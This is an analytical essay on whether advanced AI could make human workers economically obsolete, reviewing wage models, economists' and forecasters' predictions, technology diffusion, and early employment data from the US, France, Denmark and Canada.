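Restrepo concludes that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. Suppose 1% of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to. They would produce 1% of what workers produced in the old economy. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving would increase total output, and in a competitive economy they would already have moved. So total wages can't be lower than before.

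One gap in the argument is that people in the zone would need land, energy and minerals, and might have to outbid the AI economy for them. At $2.30 an hour, a full-time worker earns about $400 a month, which might buy a lot of software and entertainment but not a $600 room. Restrepo concedes the point about scarce resources, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

Thompson and colleagues also point out that Restrepo compares only full automation with no automation. Today's economy is somewhere in between, and wages could be higher there than at either end.

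### Weak links can raise wages until the last one breaks

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. He argues that the tasks AI can't do will limit how much the economy gains from the tasks it can do. The effect is easy to calculate if output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task:

output = 1 / average of (1 / amount of each task)

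Suppose people do one unit of each of 100 equally important tasks, and output is the harmonic mean of these amounts (one divided by the average of their reciprocals). If AI then provides unlimited amounts of 90 tasks, their reciprocals fall to zero and the average falls from 1 to 0.1, so output rises tenfold. It can't rise further unless people do more of the other ten tasks. If all the workers move to those ten and do ten times as much of each, output reaches 100 times its original level. Nearly all the income then goes to the workers, because they do the only scarce work left. Partial automation could therefore make human work extremely valuable.

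The gain depends on having enough machines. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by complexity, measured by the compute a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. Workers earn more than the machines' rate of return only while each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labour. As the threshold rises, machines have to cover more tasks and workers crowd into fewer.

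The next table applies their formula to the starting point of their simulations, where machines can do 61% of tasks and workers receive 66% of all income. The starting wage is set at 100.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with the starting amount of capital | Wage with ten times as much capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 36 |
| 61% | 100 | 209 |
| 70% | 83 | 317 |
| 80% | 44 | 490 |
| 90% | 36 | 468 |
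| All | 36 | 36 |

Wages can collapse well before machines can do everything. With the starting amount of capital, wages are lowest when machines can do 82% of tasks. With ten times as much capital, workers earn nearly five times the starting wage when machines can do 80% of tasks, and they lose that gain only near full automation. The table supports the objection by Thompson and colleagues. Under full automation, wages are no lower than they would be with no automation, as Restrepo argues, but they are 64% below their starting level.

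Korinek and Suh simulate four paths:

- If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never run out of tasks, output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep pace.
- If human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it in 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the end. Output eventually grows by 18% a year.
- If machines reach that maximum in five years, the collapse comes after about three.
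- If machines quickly take over a large share of tasks but a long tail remains, wages collapse and then recover from about the ninth year, once capital has caught up.

The last path would be terrible to live through, but it is displacement rather than obsolescence, because the need for human work returns.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the complexity of human tasks has a limit. Korinek and Suh suggest that it might, because the brain's computing power is finite. If machines could do all human work, only the paths with a limit would apply, unless people chose to keep some tasks for themselves.

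Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If AI also automates research, better technology can make wages grow again even after a collapse. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, workers eventually lose their premium even on the first path. In one simulation, wages peak after about ten years and the premium is gone after 25. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to matter but don't combine them, so the model can't show which effect would be larger.

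### Expertise and new kinds of work

These models treat workers as largely interchangeable, but automation can raise pay in one occupation and lower it in another. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two clerical jobs that seemed equally exposed to computers 40 years ago. Since then, accounting clerks' wages have risen by 39% and their numbers have fallen by 32%, while inventory clerks' wages have fallen by 13% and their numbers have grown by 175%.

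Computers took over accounting clerks' simple tasks, such as filing and arithmetic, and left the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so it paid better. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the complicated tracking and pricing and left the counting and stocking, which almost anyone could do. Autor and Thompson found that, across 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018, wages rose by 18% when the expertise a job required rose by one standard deviation.

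By the same reasoning, it matters to the bookkeeper at the building firm which tasks AI takes over first. If AI records the invoices and bookkeepers still handle disputes with tax inspectors, the firm needs fewer bookkeepers but may pay them more. If AI handles the tax questions and the bookkeeper only phones the site manager about receipts, many more people can do the job, and it pays less.

Autor and Thompson also stress that technology creates work nobody foresaw. About 60% of American employment in 2018 was in specialities that didn't exist in 1940. They are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050.

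Korinek and Suh have a strong reply to the argument from new work. They think new jobs only recombine old tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did long before language models. A machine that could do every basic task could therefore do any new job as soon as someone invented it. The historical record is good evidence about partial automation, but all of it comes from times when machines couldn't do the new work.

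Autor and Thompson accept that human expertise might lose all its scarcity value. They worry that this could weaken democracy, because citizens whom others see as claimants rather than contributors may lose political influence. One of their proposals is to give everyone a stake in productive assets from birth.

### Are workers like horses?

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. They too had a comparative advantage in some jobs, but most were no longer worth the cost of feeding. If a horse costs $5 a day to keep and saves its owner $3 of tractor time, the owner sells it. The cost of replacing a person with compute caps wages in the same way. If that compute costs less than food and rent, the person can't live on what employers will pay.

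Leontief's comparison is therefore sound about the price of labour if machines can do everything people can do and food and housing don't get cheaper along with compute. Neither condition holds today. People have also repeatedly moved into new occupations, whereas horses had little to offer except muscle.

Unlike horses, people can vote, as Leontief pointed out, and they can own shares in the machines, so a person without wages can still live well. But this protection is uneven, since 40% of Americans have no meaningful exposure to capital markets, according to Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, whom Lichtenberg cites.

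People in the United States keep several million horses today, mostly for riding, racing and companionship, because they want a horse rather than because they need transport. People may likewise keep paying for some work because they want a person to do it.

### How many jobs could stay human by choice?

Thompson and colleagues give sport as the clearest case. A machine that ran the 100 metres in three seconds wouldn't replace a sprinter, because spectators pay to watch a person struggle. In Restrepo's terms, α is infinite for such work, so his cap doesn't apply to it.

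He argues that this is rarer than people think. A patient might prefer a human therapist to a slightly worse machine, but perhaps not to one as skilled as the world's best therapists and available at any hour. Many people who say they want a human may really want patience, attention or accountability, and a machine might provide some of these.

Law and custom can also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call such jobs "nostalgic" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They don't expect all of these jobs to last. If machines proved much fairer than human judges, it would be hard to justify leaving decisions to people.

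The jobs people most often mention in this debate employ few workers. Clergy, judges, lawmakers, athletes and coaches probably number fewer than a million in the United States, or under 0.7% of employees. Jury service provides almost no employment, since jurors serve for only a few days and receive a token payment.

Care and teaching employ far more people. In 2023, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 9 million workers in education and libraries, 7 million in healthcare support, 3 million registered nurses, 3 million workers in personal care, and 2 million each in social services and in arts, entertainment and sport. The total is 26 million, or 17% of employees. This estimate is generous because it assumes that people would insist on a human for all of that work, including the paperwork. If they insisted on one for half of it, the share would be about 9%.

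The share could grow as people got richer. Thompson and colleagues note that people with higher incomes spend more of their money on healthcare, education and entertainment. The number of jobs then depends on three things:

share of workers employed = share of income spent on human-made work × output per worker / wage

Workers receive about 60% of income in rich countries, so the average wage is about 0.6 of output per worker. If people spent 10% of all income on work they wanted humans to do, that spending would employ 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17% of workers, at today's average wage. If output per worker grew sixfold and wages stayed the same, the same 10% would employ everyone. Sixfold growth would take about 90 years at 2% a year, but about 11 at the 18% that Korinek and Suh simulate after full automation.

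Even a modest preference for human work could therefore keep most people employed in a much richer economy. But the calculation assumes that the people who receive the income want these services. If most of the income goes to a few chip owners, they may not want tens of millions of carers and teachers. Governments could tax them and pay for the care and teaching, but employment would then depend as much on politics as on the preference for human work.

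A government could also slow automation by law. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, limiting automation from about the fourteenth year keeps wages growing. The limits reduce output only slightly at first, but eventually the country gives up almost all the output it could have had. Countries that compete with less cautious ones would find such limits hard to sustain.

### In which senses would people be obsolete?

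If machines can do every task, people are by definition obsolete in the capability sense. They are also obsolete in the occupation sense, except in jobs where being human is part of the service. Whether they are obsolete in the cost sense depends on wages, because a person who costs less than the compute can still compete. The models differ mainly on whether people would be obsolete in the market and dispensability senses.

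| Model | Market sense: too little pay to live on? | Dispensability sense: would the economy run as well without people? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative advantage | Possible, since it sets no minimum wage | No, because human work still adds something |
| Restrepo | Not for workers as a group, unless land and other scarce resources become too expensive | Nearly, because human work adds a vanishing share of output |
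| Weak links | No, while people do scarce tasks and there is enough capital | No, until machines can do the last essential task |
| Korinek and Suh, complexity has a limit | Possible, since pay falls by about 64% in the example without other technical progress | Nearly, as capital keeps growing and human work doesn't |
| Korinek and Suh, no limit | For some years if automation outruns capital, and permanently if it always does | No, because some tasks always need people |
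| Autor and Thompson | Yes, if human expertise loses all its scarcity value, but not if new work keeps needing it | No, while people are still needed to choose goals and make judgements |

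## How soon would capable AI show up in jobs and wages?

Before a machine can take over work, employers have to find out what it can do, pay for it and reorganise around it. AI's effect on jobs could therefore lag behind its abilities by years or decades, depending on how quickly it spreads from first availability into ordinary use, a process called diffusion. Models of wages after full automation leave out this delay because they assume that machines are already doing the work.

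The most detailed forecasts of this effect come from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average. Most of the results group the company staff and policy researchers together as "AI experts".

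### Three scenarios for 2030

Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030, similar to those in the LEAP survey. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all five-day jobs of this kind, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory.

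The researchers told respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The rapid scenario would therefore make people nearly obsolete in the cost sense for most tasks, whether or not employers had started to replace them.

In the table, the chances are averages and the other figures are medians. "Overall" forecasts reflect everything the respondent believes, including how likely each scenario is. Growth is the yearly average over five years. The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, was 62.6% in January 2025.

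| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
| Chance of moderate progress | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Chance of rapid progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| GDP growth to 2030, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| GDP growth to 2030, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| GDP growth to 2050, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
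| GDP growth to 2050, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation in 2030, overall | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Participation in 2030, rapid scenario | 59.1% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.6% |
| Participation in 2050, overall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Participation in 2050, rapid scenario | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

The researchers invited 4,866 experts, but only 147 finished the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for being especially well known, such as Nobel laureates. The survey also closed before most of the advances of 2026. When LEAP's panel answered similar questions in February, it thought rapid progress more likely but gave much the same economic forecasts. News about AI's abilities may therefore have little effect on economists' forecasts.

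### Why do economists expect so little change?

The average economist gives a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress, and the median economist expects economic growth of 2.5% a year, barely above the 2.4% of the previous five years. These forecasts are consistent, because economists' medians for growth to 2030 are 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one, which average about 2.5% when weighted by the probability of each scenario. It is puzzling that they expect growth to be only 1.3 percentage points higher in the rapid scenario, where AI outperforms every freelance programmer, than in the slow one.

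*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives the economists' reasons. Many noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Some expected that tasks still requiring people would hold back the rest of the economy, or that power plants and data centres would take too long to build. Others mentioned ageing, lower immigration and trade wars. A few thought rapid progress could itself reduce growth by causing unrest or putting many people out of work.

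Ageing and trade wars would reduce growth in all three scenarios, so they don't explain why the scenarios differ so little. Slow diffusion explains the small differences in 2030, but it is a weaker explanation for 2050. By then employers would have had twenty years to use the AI of the rapid scenario, yet the median economist expects growth of only 3.5%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to the past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

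Economists also disagree more about what capable AI would do than about whether it will arrive. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario accounted for 40% of the total variation in forecasts of participation in 2050, while disagreement about how likely the scenarios are accounted for only 0.2%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. In 2025, Tom Cunningham of METR had argued instead that people disagree about AI and not about economics, and Anthropic's survey of expectations also suggested this. Both views could be right, because Cunningham was also considering people who expect far more from AI than these economists do. Two economists can also imagine quite different machines when they read the word "rapid", which would make a disagreement about AI look like one about economics.

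Other polls of economists are less precise. According to Karger and colleagues, most members of the Clark Center's panel of leading American economists agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much.

### Would 55% participation mean people were obsolete?

In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects participation to fall to 55% by 2050. Interpolating linearly between the 2030 and 2050 forecasts gives about 58% at the end of 2036, compared with 60% in the overall forecast.

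The economists expect AI to cause only part of the fall. Even if AI progress is slow, they expect a rate of 59.2% in 2050, mostly because the population is ageing. The 4.2-point gap between that and their 55% forecast is the part due to AI. It equals about 11 million of today's 270 million American adults, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. But the Congressional Budget Office projects a rate of about 62% in 2050. If it is right about ageing, either the economists' 55% is too low or AI would have to cause nearly all of the fall.

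The participation rate also doesn't show why people are out of the labour force. It was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. The economists estimated that a universal basic income of $1,000 a month would by itself lower participation by two percentage points in 2030, but people who stop working because they can afford to are not obsolete.

The economists' other forecasts for the rapid scenario don't suggest that workers in general would become obsolete in the market sense. With unemployment at 6%, about 52 of every 100 adults would have a job in 2050, compared with about 60 in 2025. Workers' share of income would fall from 55% to 45%, but output would grow about 2.3-fold, so average pay per worker would nearly double. Median household income would rise by only 24%, from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000 after inflation. These forecasts are medians from separate questions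 and may not be consistent with each other, but they suggest that most of the gain would go to people who are already well off. Averages also wouldn't show whether some of the 10 million could no longer get a job that pays a living wage, which remains possible.

People would not be obsolete in the sense of being dispensable either, since employers would be unlikely to pay workers 45% of all income if they could do as well without them. The economists' preferred remedy also suggests that they expect workers to be displaced. About 72% support paying for displaced workers to retrain, which makes sense only if there will be jobs to retrain for. A government job guarantee has the support of 14% of the economists and 57% of the public.

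When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full forecasts for the rapid scenario, they found a more alarming possibility than the median: about a one in seven chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050. Combined with the 14% chance of rapid progress, that gives about a 2% chance of a drop in participation unprecedented in modern American history.

### How long did factories take to electrify?

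Electricity is the usual example of slow diffusion. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power that drove machines in American factories. They supplied just over half by about 1920 and nearly 80% by 1929.

Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to electricity. A steam engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor saved little. The large gains came from giving every machine its own motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. That often meant building a new factory while the old one still worked. Redesigning factories around electricity took more than forty years, according to *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a report for the Carnegie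 Endowment.

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect AI to spread no faster than electric motors did. In 2024, workers used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in about 3% of their working hours. The median economist expects that share to reach 10% in 2030 and 40% in 2050. If AI followed the S-shaped curve of electric motors from 1900 to 1920, the share would be a little over 60% in 2050, which is about what economists expect in the rapid scenario. The comparison is loose because AI may never be much use in some jobs.

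### "AI as normal technology"

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will take decades to transform the economy. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares it with electricity and the internet. They expect the change to be slow even if AI keeps improving, because inventing a better model, turning it into a dependable product and getting organisations to change how they work are separate steps, and better models directly speed up only the first.

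The later steps depend on people and institutions. A hospital can't learn how often a system makes a rare, fatal mistake until it has used the system on many patients. A company may keep its records in dozens of incompatible programs. Somebody also has to decide who pays when the AI makes a mistake. In medicine, law and finance, licensing rules limit what AI may do. More capable AI doesn't remove these obstacles, and employers may want stronger evidence before they trust it with more important work.

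Reliability matters more than average performance here, because a firm that can't tell which results are wrong has to check them all. Tawil reports that Narayanan and Kapoor found only modest gains in reliability over nearly two years, while ability improved rapidly. Self-driving cars, which also have to cope with rare situations, took more than twenty years to become dependable.

French firms' experience so far fits this view. Genre and Parpais (2026), in a survey of about 7,000 firms for the Banque de France, found that two thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI early in the year. Only 31% of these users, or about one in five of all firms that size, had seen any gain in productivity. Firms can start using AI within months, but most haven't yet benefited from it.

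The argument is weaker where it relies on what AI can't do. Tawil illustrates AI's limits with March's best score on the Remote Labor Index, 4%, but by July the best score had risen to 16%. Obstacles inside organisations are less likely to disappear that quickly.

### Could AI spread faster than electricity?

An AI agent can do some of the work a company needs to do to adopt AI, whereas an electric motor couldn't help redesign the factory that used it. The agent can read the company's old software, write programs that connect it to new systems, move the records across and draft instructions for the staff. Companies can therefore adopt AI faster as it improves, and they can rent it by the hour without putting up a building.

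New firms can avoid most of the reorganisation because they have no old routines to change and nobody to dismiss. A bookkeeping company founded in 2027 could use AI agents for nearly everything from the start and hire a handful of people to deal with clients. Established firms would then have to copy it or lose customers, even if they had planned to move slowly.

If such companies have 1% of a market and their sales double every year relative to those of traditional firms, they would have half the market in six to seven years. If doubling took two years, they would need about thirteen. One of the forecasters quoted on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* also expects new firms to need several years to displace old ones. For comparison, the forecaster notes that the number of American photo-processing workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, although digital cameras had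 already made most of their work unnecessary.

Some evidence suggests that AI helps new companies. Tawil describes an experiment in which randomly chosen start-ups received training in using AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. But very young companies have little revenue to begin with, and the result doesn't show that these companies could do without staff.

Newcomers also can't avoid every delay, because they need licences, insurance and customers who will trust them with private records. If tax inspectors take two years to query a return, a new firm can't quickly build a five-year record of clean audits, however capable its AI is.

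A lag of five to ten years therefore seems more likely than forty for office work in which mistakes do little harm and are easy to find. On that estimate, AI would have to do office work reliably by about 2030 to transform office employment by the end of 2036. The lag of decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect is more plausible for medicine, law and most physical work.

### Where the alarmed, the patient and the excited disagree

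Tawil sorts opinion on AI and jobs into three camps. The alarmed camp includes Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek. Its members expect AI to do many work tasks reliably within five to ten years and doubt that enough new jobs will follow. The patient camp, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, expects this to take more than ten years. Members of the excited camp, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, differ on how fast AI will improve but expect it to create more work for people than it removes.

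The alarmed and the patient disagree mainly about timing. If the patient are right, a 50-year-old bookkeeper can probably retire before the job disappears, but slow adoption doesn't guarantee that anyone will need bookkeepers in 2060. The excited can accept everything the alarmed believe about AI's abilities and still expect people to find work. So the disagreement about obsolescence is mostly between the alarmed and the excited, and a patient person could side with either about the long run. Tawil adds that the camps could be right at different times, if adoption is slow at first and then a breakthrough brings sudden change.

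Much of this disagreement is about how much more people will buy when something gets cheaper. If AI halves the hours a bookkeeper needs for each client, the number of bookkeeping jobs stays the same only if clients buy twice as much bookkeeping. Few building firms need more invoice recording than they already buy, though some might pay for monthly financial advice they couldn't afford before.

Tawil gives examples of automation both cutting and adding jobs. When a supermarket replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout machines and one supervisor, customers don't buy more groceries. But Finnish manufacturers that bought advanced machinery between 1994 and 2018 increased their employment by 23%, because they used it to make new products. The machines couldn't do the new work themselves, as in Autor and Thompson's examples of new occupations, but AI might be able to.

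### American payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the source of the best-known employment figures of 2026, found no sign of widespread job losses. It used records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, and ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

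Young workers did much worse. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. This left their employment in the more exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19% figure measures how far young people's employment has shifted between occupations, not the share of jobs they have lost. Total employment in this age group, which is a better measure of lost work, was only about 2% lower than in November 2022. If a young person who would have become a programmer becomes a nurse instead, the exposed group shrinks and the unexposed group grows, and both changes widen the gap.

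Several findings suggest that AI is at least partly responsible. The gap keeps widening, and it appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them, as happened at Anthropic. But the gap is smaller between occupations with similar education levels, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured what AI caused.

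ADP's records are detailed enough to show a change in one age group within months. They are less useful for finding AI-first companies, because the main sample includes only firms that existed throughout the period. The result holds when the researchers add firms that opened or closed, but ADP's customers may not be typical of new businesses.

An effect of this size would not be visible in national employment totals. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of employees and half of them are in exposed jobs, losing 19% of those jobs would lower total employment by less than 1%. Ordinary job growth over three and a half years would more than offset that.

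### France, Denmark and Canada

*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), found a similar pattern in France. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where AI can easily do or assist with the tasks. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But firms that use AI intensively don't employ significantly fewer people than other firms.

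Both findings can be true because fewer employees are also leaving. A firm of 100 people that loses 15 a year and hires 15 replacements stays the same size if both numbers fall to 12. Nobody is dismissed, but three fewer applicants get a job. A study of total headcount can't detect the drop in hiring, while a study of hiring alone can make it look like a loss of jobs.

Comparing firms has another weakness, because growing companies may adopt AI sooner. The Banque de France (2026) also reported that euro-area firms in manufacturing and services that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. If those firms would have grown anyway, their growth could hide jobs that AI had replaced. A Danish study that Karger and colleagues cite found a decline in young people's employment much like the American one, but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI. Either something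 else caused the decline, or the effect spreads beyond the firms that use AI, for example because their competitors also hire less.

The evidence for AI's role is weaker in Canada. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Totals by occupation can rule out a collapse in employment but could hide a change confined to beginners. A later Statistics Canada study looked directly at youth hiring and found little evidence that AI was to blame for its decline, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics reported that hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so a generally weak market for young workers may explain much of the decline.

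The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people's chances of finding work had worsened in highly exposed occupations relative to others, while workers in both kinds of occupation were about equally likely to lose or leave their jobs. That is close to the French and American pattern. But the bank dates the rise in unemployment risk from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't have started it.

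### Why haven't wages fallen?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers have adjusted headcount and left base pay largely unchanged. Research that Karger and colleagues cite found that wages in industries highly exposed to AI have not fallen, although employment there has lagged behind the rest of the economy since 2022.

Stable average wages are only weak evidence that demand for labour has held up. If an office employs eight people at $120,000 and two juniors at $60,000, average pay is $108,000. If the juniors leave and are not replaced, the average rises to $120,000 without anyone getting a raise. Employers also tend to avoid cutting the pay of existing staff, so a fall in demand for labour will probably appear first in hiring. Researchers would learn more from changes in starting pay for the same job, and from the earnings of people who trained for an occupation exposed to AI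 but had to take other work.

### What do forecasters expect by 2035?

Metaculus' forecasters expect total US employment to be 1% higher in 2027 than in 2025, but 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. By comparison, the US lost about 6% of its jobs in the recession that began in 2007, but recovered them within several years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3% over the decade, which Metaculus treats as the likely outcome if AI has little effect. The forecast for 2035 is about 7%, or roughly 11 million jobs, below that projection. Karger and colleagues attribute about as many lost jobs to AI in their rapid scenario, but only by 2050. The baselines differ, but Metaculus' forecasters clearly expect AI to affect jobs sooner than the economists do.

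Forecasters also expect the average working week to become about two hours shorter. If it is now about 38 hours, total hours worked would fall by around 9%, more than twice the percentage fall in jobs. They still expect median wages to rise. New graduates would fare worst, with an unemployment rate nearly double that of 2025. Forecasters expect large cuts among software developers, lawyers and sales representatives, but only a mild decline among teachers, because they think parents and schools will want a person in the classroom. They expect robots to displace some warehouse workers by 2035, although those jobs rank as fairly safe in studies of exposure to language models.

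We can't tell from these forecasts how much of the change AI would cause. Metaculus has asked its forecasters what would happen if AI stopped improving at about its 2026 level, but hasn't yet published a comparison. The forecasters also disagree more widely than the published medians show. One forecaster expects mass unemployment by 2035, while another thinks many jobs include a long list of small tasks that AI will take years to learn. Most questions on Metaculus cover much shorter periods, so its good record is only weak evidence of how well its forecasters can predict employment in 2035.
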